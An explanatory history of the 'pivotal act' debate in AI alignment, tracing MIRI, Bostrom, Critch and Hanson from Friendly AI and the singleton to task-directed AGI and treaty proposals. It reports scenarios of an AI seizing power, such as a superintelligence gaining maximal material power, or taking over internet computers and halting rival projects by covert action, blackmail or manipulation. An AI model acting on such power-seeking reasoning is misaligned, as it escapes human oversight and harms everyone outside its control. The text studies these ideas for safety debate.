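# The History of the Pivotal Act Debate in AI Alignment

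## What the pivotal act debate is about

A pivotal act is a single deliberate action that decisively secures a good outcome from the development of very powerful AI, or makes one far more likely. In most versions, the action stops every other project from building an AI that could destroy the world. The idea comes from AI safety research, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Few people outside MIRI's circle used the term until late 2021, when MIRI began publishing conversations between its staff and other researchers. In 2022, an open dispute followed over whether any one group should plan such an act, or whether many people and institutions should reach the same result together. MIRI has since turned to campaigning for governments to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, and people can reasonably disagree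 about whether this is another form of the old idea or a replacement for it.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, so a program that only plays chess does not count. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *The Problem*, an introduction from MIRI (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), includes economic and military ability as well as scientific. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend, without catastrophic side effects. The people in this debate worry about AI that is both very capable and badly aligned.

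Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good described how it might happen in 1964, in a paragraph that *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes at length. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all such activities could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bensinger and colleagues give a simpler reason to expect AI to move quickly past the human level, which is that it has already done so on narrower tasks. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

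A plan in which one team stops all the others is much easier to picture if takeoff is fast. Suppose the first team to build an AGI is six months ahead of the next. If takeoff takes ten years, the leader has a somewhat better product. If it takes six weeks, the leader has a superintelligence while the runner-up still has a machine about as intelligent as a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate the world.

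These questions are still current. In *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026), Croxton reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and jefftk cites an AI Futures Project forecast that an intelligence explosion will start, also in 2027.

### The second project

If the leading team builds a safe AGI while other teams continue their own projects, one of those teams may eventually build an unsafe one. The first team's success does not by itself protect anyone from that.

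In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, set out the argument in numbered steps in order to attack it. The first step is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully with human values. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. Critch accepted both steps, though he wanted to change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. He rejected the conclusion that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

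Some people question an earlier step in the argument than Critch did, the claim that other AI projects need to be stopped at all. A commenter on his post asked why a safe AI in the lead could not protect people while the other projects continued, for example by deploying vaccines against new viruses or threatening to shut down any AI that tried to do mass harm. Whether that would work depends on how much powerful AI favours attack over defence, which nobody has settled.

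In this debate, the "acute risk period" is the time during which some actor could build a world-destroying AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Delaying such an AI is different from ending this period. In the comments under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a post by Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong, one participant complained that others were stretching "pivotal act" to cover anything that held AGI back for a few years or decades. Another answered that a delay can qualify if it is paired with a plan for using the extra time to reach a lasting solution, such as a six-year delay paired with a plan that needs six years.

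### An act or a process

Pivotal acts are "good events that upset the current gameboard", according to the definition hosted on LessWrong. This usage dates from about late 2021; earlier MIRI writing also applied the word "pivotal" to catastrophes. The newer definition doesn't require a lone actor, force, or AI. But many people who hear the term think of one AI company using its AGI to shut down the others, and the term has roughly that meaning in Critch's first post.

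The stock example did a lot to establish this picture. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AGI that builds tiny self-replicating machines and uses them only to melt all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. Newcomers have had trouble separating the example from the definition. *Pivotal act*, an entry in a personal wiki, lists the GPU example but offers only a guess at the term's meaning, and asks whether it also covers destroying the world.

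In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch proposed the pivotal process as an alternative to the pivotal act. He distinguished a pivotal outcome, which is a safer state of the world, from the way of reaching it. In a pivotal act, a single institution imposes the outcome, while in a pivotal process, several states and companies each build a part of it, in separate steps and under their own authority. Both routes could in principle end with the same equipment in the same places.

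The debate contains several disagreements, which do not always divide people the same way. One is about who acts. For Critch, an act comes from a single agent-like entity, whether a person, an institution or an AI system, so a treaty that twenty states negotiate and carry out would count as a process. Others use the term differently. A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, for example, wrote of all the major world governments jointly implementing a pivotal act. Two people can therefore want the same treaty and still argue about whether it is a pivotal act, and a fair amount of the 2022 exchange is partly an argument of this kind.

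Critch defines force as anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, so hacking into a competitor's servers qualifies even if nobody gets hurt. Regulation and treaties, by contrast, rest on some kind of consent. The distinction isn't always clear, because states that agreed to halt AI development would still have to deal with companies or other states that continued.

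The debate is also about timing. A team that plans to act with an AGI has to wait until it has one. Critch thought a company could start much sooner, by showing influential outsiders what its unfinished systems could already do and letting them help bring in regulation. MIRI now wants governments to step in before AGI arrives. Its 2024 communications strategy aims to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts terms under which states would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications. Support for slowing AI development has grown. In September 2026, in the days after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears of human extinction, the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown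 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #81*). According to MIRI, more than a thousand employees have also asked for one.

The last point in dispute is whether a pivotal act requires AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that nothing people could do unaided would be strong enough, so a pivotal act needs a system that can work out things its makers cannot. Critch answers that having an AGI does not oblige anyone to use it against other projects. A halt of the kind MIRI now proposes would have to begin without AGI.

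When these distinctions are combined, a lab that uses its own AGI to melt its rivals' chips is at one extreme, and a treaty that bans AGI before anyone builds it is at the other. Many plans fall in between. A government that seized the world's chip factories tomorrow with ordinary soldiers would be acting alone and by force, but before AGI and without its help. A treaty whose inspectors relied on very advanced AI would be the opposite in nearly every respect.

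### The people and where they wrote

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to make it do so, and the institute turned to that problem. His early name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay beneficial to humanity was Friendly AI. The institute took its present name in January 2013 (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that until about 2022 it had focused mainly on technical research into building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and that it had more recently worked on raising the alarm.

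Two of Yudkowsky's colleagues appear often below. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, is MIRI's president and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger joined MIRI in 2013, according to its *Our Team* page, and has explained the institute's research and strategy to outsiders since then.

Bostrom, working outside the institute, supplied some of the vocabulary, including "singleton", which he coined for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership, some of it hostile. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk at a web conference in Zagreb, described Bostrom's book as a synthesis of "the alarmist view of AI".

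Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, has been Yudkowsky's most persistent critic on takeoff. He expected a more gradual takeoff, with many groups at similar levels and no sudden leap by a single project, though it could still come soon. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn how soon extremely capable AI might arrive if current trends continue.

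Most of the debate took place in blog posts and their comments. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI, in February 2009 and seeded it with his earlier essays. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for technical work on alignment, and many posts appear on both. Yudkowsky also used Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, more or less as a private textbook for the field he hoped to build, by Raemon's account. Arbital never quite left its trial stage, and LessWrong now hosts its article on pivotal acts.

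Raemon first heard people discussing the term in 2020, although Arbital had carried an article on it since 2015, and thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition. Another commenter suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the Arbital article describes were perhaps half a dozen people talking in the MIRI office. That was a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that early statements about what "researchers" meant describe the whole field. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, the forum's index to the subject, includes both the long conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky and a reader's question about whether metal-eating bacteria would work as a pivotal act.

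### Turning points, 2001–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2001 | The Singularity Institute publishes version 1.0 of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Arbital carries an article defining "pivotal act" |
| 15 November 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky publish the conversation with the example of melting all GPUs |
| 19 April 2022 | Critch argues against planning a pivotal act |
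| June 2022 | Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, denies that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out a pivotal act |
| 17 June 2022 | Critch proposes pivotal processes as the alternative |
| 2024 | MIRI puts policy and communications ahead of alignment research |
| 2025 | Scher and colleagues at MIRI draft an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
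| September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and chief executives of AI companies call for a slowdown |

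## Friendly AI and the singleton, 2000–2014

The Arbital article that defined "pivotal act" dates from 2015. By then Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing for more than a decade about a world in which one powerful AI, or whoever controlled it, kept everyone else from building a dangerous one. They used other names for this and usually had more in mind than stopping rival projects. In Yudkowsky's earliest version, the AI itself would decide whether to take charge.

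### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky set out his plan in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length essay for the Singularity Institute. He wanted a Friendly AI to keep benefiting people however much it improved, so he ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such safeguards might work for a while, but he expected the AI to outgrow them.

Yudkowsky called a successfully Friendly AI a "Transition Guide" once it had passed the human level and could affect the world in ways no group of people could. Such an AI would have to decide whether to acquire this power and how to use it. Yudkowsky thought it should race to superintelligence and gain as much material power as it could. He reasoned that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that a mind with a different origin need not share that tendency. He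 admitted that his conclusion depended entirely on the assumption that power corrupts only humans, and he wanted the AI to be able to check this for itself.

The Sysop Scenario was Yudkowsky's picture of what might come next. A superintelligence would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space, much as a sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer system. Yudkowsky came to the idea through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of people live as software inside computers a few metres across, called polises. He complained that Egan never explains why everyone in this future has become peaceful, when one malicious polis could use such advanced technology to attack its neighbours or torture simulated people in secret. A Sysop would prevent this in roughly the way that file permissions stop one computer user from deleting another's work. People could do what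 they liked with what was theirs, but the system would refuse actions that would harm someone without their consent.

No hostile superintelligence could arise in such a world, because the Sysop could stop anyone from assembling the hardware for one. A pivotal act is meant to achieve the same result, but the Sysop achieves it by governing everything indefinitely. An AI could meet MIRI's later definition by doing far less, such as destroying every dangerous project and then switching itself off, leaving people to settle the rest.

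Yudkowsky also expected that a team might need to keep a takeoff secret, because he feared that news of it would set off a worldwide panic unless society had got used to the idea of superintelligence by then. He wanted any project that found itself in the middle of a takeoff to call an adviser, whom the institute hoped to employ, and he wanted the adviser to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. He had little hope of help from governments. In the policy part of the essay, he marked regulation and the relinquishment of AI with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus.

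### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, Yudkowsky turned to what the first superintelligence should be for. He proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. (He joked in the introduction that the essay would be good until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that it had taken two days.)

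Yudkowsky explained coherent extrapolated volition with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it holds one. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A would give him what he asked for without helping him. "Volition" is Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating it in harder cases means asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people's strongly oppose them. To make the procedure cautious, Yudkowsky required less agreement for the AI to prevent something than to steer the world into one particular future. A young AI that finds humanity's wishes too contradictory should leave the matter pending, call a programmer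 or shut down.

Two of his reasons for this scheme apply to any plan in which one team builds superintelligence first. He did not want the programmers to hijack humanity's destiny. He also worried that a team that wrote its own moral opinions into a superintelligence might impose them on everyone permanently, including opinions it would have dropped after another twenty years of thought. Under the 2004 scheme, the programmers' wishes count no more than anyone else's.

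He also wanted to avoid giving anyone alive a motive to fight over the AI. Rival groups would have a reason to hurry, steal or sabotage if the AI served whichever team won, but they would gain nothing by switching it on first if it carried out the same procedure for everyone. For example, a religious believer who is sure that better-informed people would come to share the faith should be content with a procedure that makes people better informed.

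This works only if rivals trust the leading team's competence as well as its motives. In 2004, nobody knew how to build such a system. Yudkowsky wrote that a designer's good intentions would not affect the outcome until someone solved the technical problem. He compared arguing about what a Friendly AI should do to planning the victory party before the revolution.

He also thought it was easier to build a dangerous AI than a Friendly one. A team could produce a self-improving AI, and wipe out the human species, by trial and error, without understanding why its methods worked. Faster computers made trial and error easier every year, but they did nothing to make an AI Friendly. The plan was therefore to raise the money, find the people, solve the problem of Friendliness and launch a superintelligence before anyone else built a self-improving AI that was not Friendly.

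### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom came to the subject from a wider interest in threats to human survival, including AI. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that agreement among all states can be slow or impossible to reach, and that a powerful country or a coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to act alone and pre-emptively against such a threat, even if this infringed other countries' sovereignty. This is already an argument for one actor using force to protect everybody, though the actor is a state or a coalition and need not have an AI.

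His note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), based on remarks he had published informally in 2002, describes a singleton as having a single agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. This agency can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

Many arrangements fit this description. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing could thwart it. Bostrom also allowed for a moral code that spreads until everyone follows it and enforces it on everyone else. A singleton need not be uniform or conspicuous. A superintelligent singleton like the Sysop might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so quietly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it from day to day.

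Bostrom thought the main benefit of a singleton would be solving problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers cannot solve because each has a reason to defect. He also worried that a single state or elite could gain a decisive technological advantage, perhaps through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. That state or elite might itself become a singleton, so his remedy was to create one beforehand that could share the benefits more fairly.

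The danger is that the singleton turns out to be bad. When a country ruins its economy, others overtake it, people emigrate, and better ideas filter in from abroad. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no other countries outside its control. It might also last forever if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough to prevent challenges from within. Bostrom added that trying to create a singleton by force while other groups still had significant power could itself be damaging and dangerous. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

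In the same note, Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies that mattered most to its security. This is close to the idea of a pivotal act, although he described what a leader could do without recommending it. A group can stop dangerous AI projects without governing the world, but it has to make sure that nobody restarts them. If that takes permanent enforcement, the group needs something like the first of Bostrom's two powers, at least over AI.

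### Local strategies and the deck of cards

Yudkowsky gave the fullest early statement of the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008. The chapter sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate for each plan to work.

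A unanimous strategy needs everybody's cooperation, because a single defector or a small group can ruin it. Yudkowsky thought such strategies unworkable and noted that people keep proposing them. A majoritarian strategy needs the support of most of some large body, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. It can work, but it takes decades and much luck, and he warned that history books mostly cover the movements that succeeded. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a specific task. Yudkowsky usually preferred local strategies, writing that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than bringing about a global political change.

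People cannot choose a strategy by preference alone, because which strategy can work depends on what AI turns out to be like. Yudkowsky described four cases.

| What one AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones | Most AIs must be Friendly |
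| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | Even one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unFriendly ones | Somebody must build a Friendly AI |
| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity | If that first AI is Friendly, it can prevent hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | The first AI past the threshold must be Friendly |
| One AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly AIs do | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another | Nobody may ever build a bad one |

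Yudkowsky called the situation in the third row a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for everybody depends on the nature of the first mind to cross some key threshold. He offered three examples of such a threshold. In the first, an AI passes the point at which self-improvement sustains itself and reaches superintelligence within weeks, before any other project has got that far. In the second, two AIs are almost level, but one solves protein folding three days before the other and invents nanotechnology six hours before it, a lead that might be enough to disable its competitor's research. In the third, an AI takes over the internet's computers, keeps other AIs off them, and then halts or slows rival projects through economic dominance, covert action, blackmail or manipulation.

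The self-sustaining point works like the critical point in a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom causes a certain number of others to split. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements. If the figure is 1.0006, it can continue indefinitely. A programmer might see almost no difference between the two systems until the second began improving rapidly.

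Yudkowsky illustrated the last row of the table with a deck of cards. If you keep dealing, you eventually deal the ace of clubs, which stands for an AI that kills everyone. If each new project carries an independent 10% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* projects is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after ten projects and 12% after twenty. A smaller risk per project only slows this decline. At 1% each, the chance of survival falls to about 37% after a hundred projects.

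The calculation assumes that every project carries the same risk, which might not be true. If the first project carries a 10% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all stays above about 81%, however many there are. In the majoritarian case, Yudkowsky expected researchers to learn from and repeat each other's successes, with laws that might make them disclose their safety methods. So the argument for stopping other projects depends on both the number of projects and how fast the risk per project falls. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because a single failure might be final, leaving nobody to learn from it.

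He used the same deck to argue against a compromise, building AIs that deliberately stop improving at some safe level. If these capped AIs cannot defeat uncapped ones or prevent people from building them, he argued, they "cancel out of the equation". The deck also contains an ace of hearts, a Friendly superintelligence that ends the game safely. Suppose each new project has a 10% chance of producing the ace of clubs, a 10% chance of producing the ace of hearts and an 80% chance of producing a capped AI. The game ends only when an ace turns up, and the two aces are equally likely, so humanity's chance of a safe ending is one half. Adding more capped AIs makes the game longer but doesn't change those odds.

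In the chapter, Yudkowsky did not pursue the separate possibility of a capped AI that could stop the uncapped ones. MIRI later did, under the name of task-directed AGI, when the Arbital article on pivotal acts also discussed the deck of cards.

Yudkowsky concluded that the first AI must be Friendly. He thought a sudden jump in intelligence was the most probable course but not a certain one, and he defended the plan partly as insurance. A team that prepares for a jump can switch to making most AIs Friendly if none comes, while people who prepare only for slow progress have no second chance if they are wrong. He compared this to designing a bridge for trucks, which will also carry cars, whereas a bridge designed for cars may collapse under a truck. The comparison works better for engineering than for politics. Yudkowsky himself said that movements take decades to build, so a group that put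 its early years into a local project could not simply switch to a majoritarian one later, because the movement it needed would not yet exist. The chapter also classed halting an undesirable technology, which MIRI now wants done worldwide, among the strategies that are impossible because they require unanimous cooperation.

The small institute pursuing the local strategy hoped to finish first, but it may have helped to bring in a much richer competitor. Years later, people on the Alignment Forum were still arguing, under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, about whether the strategy had been a mistake. The original poster relayed a claim that Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky had introduced him to an investor. A commenter replied that trying to build Friendly AI and publicising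 the danger of superintelligence were separate decisions, and that the story about Legg is about the second.

### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spent much of late 2008 debating Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where both wrote. Hanson disputed the idea of a single local winner. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement by one AI.

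Hanson began with a business plan for an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It intends to sell almost nothing, keep its inventions to itself, and go on using better tools to make better tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson asked what evidence an investor would want before believing this. Many real tools help improve other tools, but the resulting spurts of progress usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

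Hanson counted three earlier transitions, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and read them as evidence against a lone winner. The pioneers of industry did well, but their neighbours copied them, traded with them and hired away their workers, so the gains spread. He expected the same of AI, partly because he thought intelligence comes mostly from a huge stock of particular knowledge, built up piece by piece. If so, no small team can get far ahead with a clever idea, and projects that share and trade what they know will tend to beat projects that work in secret.

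Yudkowsky replied that none of Hanson's precedents had changed the inventors themselves. Farmers and factory owners had better tools than hunters but much the same brains. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would improve the inventor, and he knew of no economic precedent for that. The nearest comparison he could find was biological. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, separated by a modest amount of evolution, but only humans went to the Moon. He also doubted that AI projects would trade as firms do, because a piece of one AI's mind would probably not work inside an AI of a different design. If improvement does feed on itself, he argued, steady growth at a speed convenient for people would be a great coincidence, so he expected progress either to stall or to accelerate sharply.

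Neither persuaded the other, and much of their disagreement was about what counts as evidence. Hanson distrusted forecasts based on new theoretical concepts that nobody had tested on familiar cases, while Yudkowsky distrusted analogies with events that lacked the feature in dispute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky conceded that hardly anyone had dealt formally with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He identified the key quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much ability an AI gains by spending its mental effort on making itself smarter.

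Today's AI systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which looks more like Hanson's stock of knowledge than one team's decisive insight. The question about self-improvement, which concerns what happens when such systems take over the research, is still open.

Hanson also objected to seeing AI development as a total war in which the winner takes everything. He warned that people who believe they are in such a war will excuse nearly anything done to win it, and that others who learn of this belief have good reason to treat them as enemies. A group could therefore bring about the war by preparing for it. Yudkowsky's 2004 scheme was meant to remove the motive for such a war by making the prize the same for everybody, but Hanson's warning still applies if outsiders do not believe in the scheme or have not heard of it.

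### Treaties, and the length of a lead

The institute briefly considered the political alternative in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, which said that a treaty restricting AI research would be hard to enforce. This was reasonable in 2010, when most AI researchers worked on ordinary computers and an inspector would have had little to look for. MIRI's later treaty proposals rely on huge data centres and specialised chips, which did not yet exist for AI.

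Bostrom gave the possibility of a single winner its most careful treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that whether the first project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world, depends on how far ahead it is and how long its takeoff lasts.

Bostrom thought that if a takeoff took hours, days or weeks, two independent projects were very unlikely to be going through one at the same time, because the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. In a takeoff lasting decades, several projects would probably be under way together, and none would be far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way.

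Bostrom looked at earlier technology races and judged that the leader is typically ahead by between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after Sputnik. Such a lead is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so we can't tell from history alone whether AI will have a single winner.

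A simple model shows how much the leader's advantage depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose that an AI's ability, suitably measured, keeps doubling and that the leader stays six months ahead. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up, which would help a company commercially but not let it dominate the world. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 8,000 times. Nobody knows what ratio would be enough for domination, and the model assumes that the runner-up cannot shorten the lead. Bostrom took seriously the possibility that it could. Rivals can copy published work, recruit the leader's staff or steal its software, and a government that noticed the project might take it over, though a faster takeoff leaves less time for any of this.

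A group with a decisive advantage also might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It could have tried to keep its monopoly by threatening or attacking any country that built a bomb, and some prominent people urged it to. Instead it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled atomic energy and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused. Bostrom used this case to discuss why people who could dominate might hold back. They may fear losing what they have, doubt that the attempt would succeed, have moral scruples, or fail to agree among themselves. He expected these restraints to be weaker in a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals, so he thought it would be more likely than a human government to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

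Towards the end of the book, he argued that projects should collaborate, and should start early. He did not conclude that a well-meaning project should try to get such an advantage for itself. While nobody knows who will finish first, each group has a selfish reason to agree to share the benefits, because it may lose. Once one group has a clear lead, it no longer has that reason, and its consent matters most.

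## The definition of a pivotal act in MIRI's writing, 2015–2020

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also distinguishes a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement, from a genie, an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. MIRI's next plan depended on this distinction. Yudkowsky's Sysop and the AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* were both sovereigns. By about 2015, Yudkowsky suspected that a safe sovereign might be impossibly hard to build, and that the first AGI should be a genie with one useful job.

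### From a sovereign to a task

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines the term as any AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. An order is limited if the AI can finish it with a bounded amount of effort and gains nothing by carrying on. Painting one car pink is a limited order, but painting as many cars pink as possible isn't, because the AI could always do more. The first drafts of the article, which are preserved on LessWrong, used Bostrom's word "genie" and included a worry, missing from the finished article, that the gain in safety might be an illusion.

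A limited task might be safer for several reasons. The AI can stop and ask its users what they meant. Its makers can try to give it only as much ability as the task needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The makers also have less to explain. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than telling it everything people value. According to the article, these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

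Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the running example of an AGI that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Nobody knows how to get a very capable AI to paint the cars and then stop without, for example, building more cars to paint or disabling anyone who owns blue paint.

A task-directed AGI also creates a moral hazard. The builders of a sovereign can abuse it mainly during development, before they hold any special power. A task-directed AGI keeps taking orders, so its owners face the temptation to abuse it for as long as they use it. Yudkowsky had designed his 2004 scheme so that rival groups would gain nothing by getting to the AI first. With a task-directed AGI, they again have a reason to get there first, because it serves whoever gives the orders.

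Christiano doubted that the change would make AI much safer. In the comments under Arbital's article, he argued that an AI that has to get every objective from a person would be at a great disadvantage, since people would have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision. He preferred an AI that predicts what its user would say and acts on the prediction. It would make mistakes, but he expected most of them to be harmless, because an AI does not need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its user would not order their own death. Yudkowsky replied that an AI searching for plans its user would approve might find one that kills everybody but that the user approves by mistake. He thought it much easier to get a cautious AI to make a burrito than to get it to predict everything people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He thought it more than 50%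 likely that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build than a cautious genie.

### What "pivotal" meant, and why Yudkowsky guarded it

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Pivotal act* discussed what an AGI would have to achieve to be more useful than one that only paints cars, which would do nothing about the next AI project. "Pivotal" originally applied to any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later. Examples included an unaligned AI taking over the universe and success in preventing all hostile superintelligences. MIRI gradually came to use the term only for good events, and in November 2021 the institute changed the article to match.

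The billion-year figure excludes harms and benefits that fade. Yudkowsky gave the example of a fault that makes robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians in many places at once. This would be a disaster but not a pivotal event, because people would bury their dead and carry on. He also excluded curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

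Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people should refuse to stretch its definition. He expected that when someone showed that a project mattered less than its supporters had thought, the supporters would look for some chain of effects that still made it relevant.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a funder who worries that AI could wipe out humanity and therefore offers grants for "AI safety". Applicants may not know how to make a superhuman AI safe, but they know they can finish a paper on how robotic vehicles put truckers out of work. They can then argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but so many other things affect growth and relations between countries that the paper would change the outcome very little.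 Yudkowsky wanted the grants to go to neglected problems where success would make a large difference by itself. Even if one of these problems turned out to be too hard, he argued, writing about truckers would make sense only if no better neglected problem remained.

Yudkowsky admitted that people would not need the guarded definition if they could calculate how much each project changed the odds of a good future, but he thought this unlikely. One drawback of his test is that it counts against slow diplomatic work as well as papers about trucking, because he named friendliness between nations as a typical pool with many inputs. He considered even a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies a borderline case.

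A harder test case was an untrusted AI that could only write proofs of theorems people had chosen in advance, in the standard formal system for mathematics. A simple program would check each proof and then discard it, so people would learn only that the theorem had a proof. This AI would have very little opportunity to harm anybody, but Yudkowsky could not think of a theorem whose provability would save the world. The machine might speed up mathematics, which might help alignment research, but this is the same kind of indirect argument as the one about truckers. He added that MIRI would make the machine a high priority if somebody found a clever use for it.

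### Fifty researchers and a joker

Yudkowsky's best example of a pivotal act involves uploading, or scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. He imagined an AI that can build machines atom by atom but whose makers have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. An AI that can't predict people should have trouble manipulating them. The makers tell the AI to build a device that scans and runs brains, and it works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as tests. The makers then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

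In one calendar year, each researcher would live through 10,000 years, and the fifty together would do 500,000 researcher-years of work. Hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers for a year would give the same total, but unlike the uploads, none of them could follow a thought for longer than a year, or wait for a colleague's result and build on it very many times. If making an AI safe took two more years of thinking, the uploads could finish in under two hours.

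Their speed would help most with work that needs mostly thought, such as the mathematical theory that MIRI specialised in. Computers outside the simulation would seem to them to run 10,000 times more slowly, so an experiment that took one hour on such a computer would feel like a wait of about fourteen months. They would also have to stay sane, and Arbital listed a separate research problem of getting an AI to simulate a brain that isn't psychotic.

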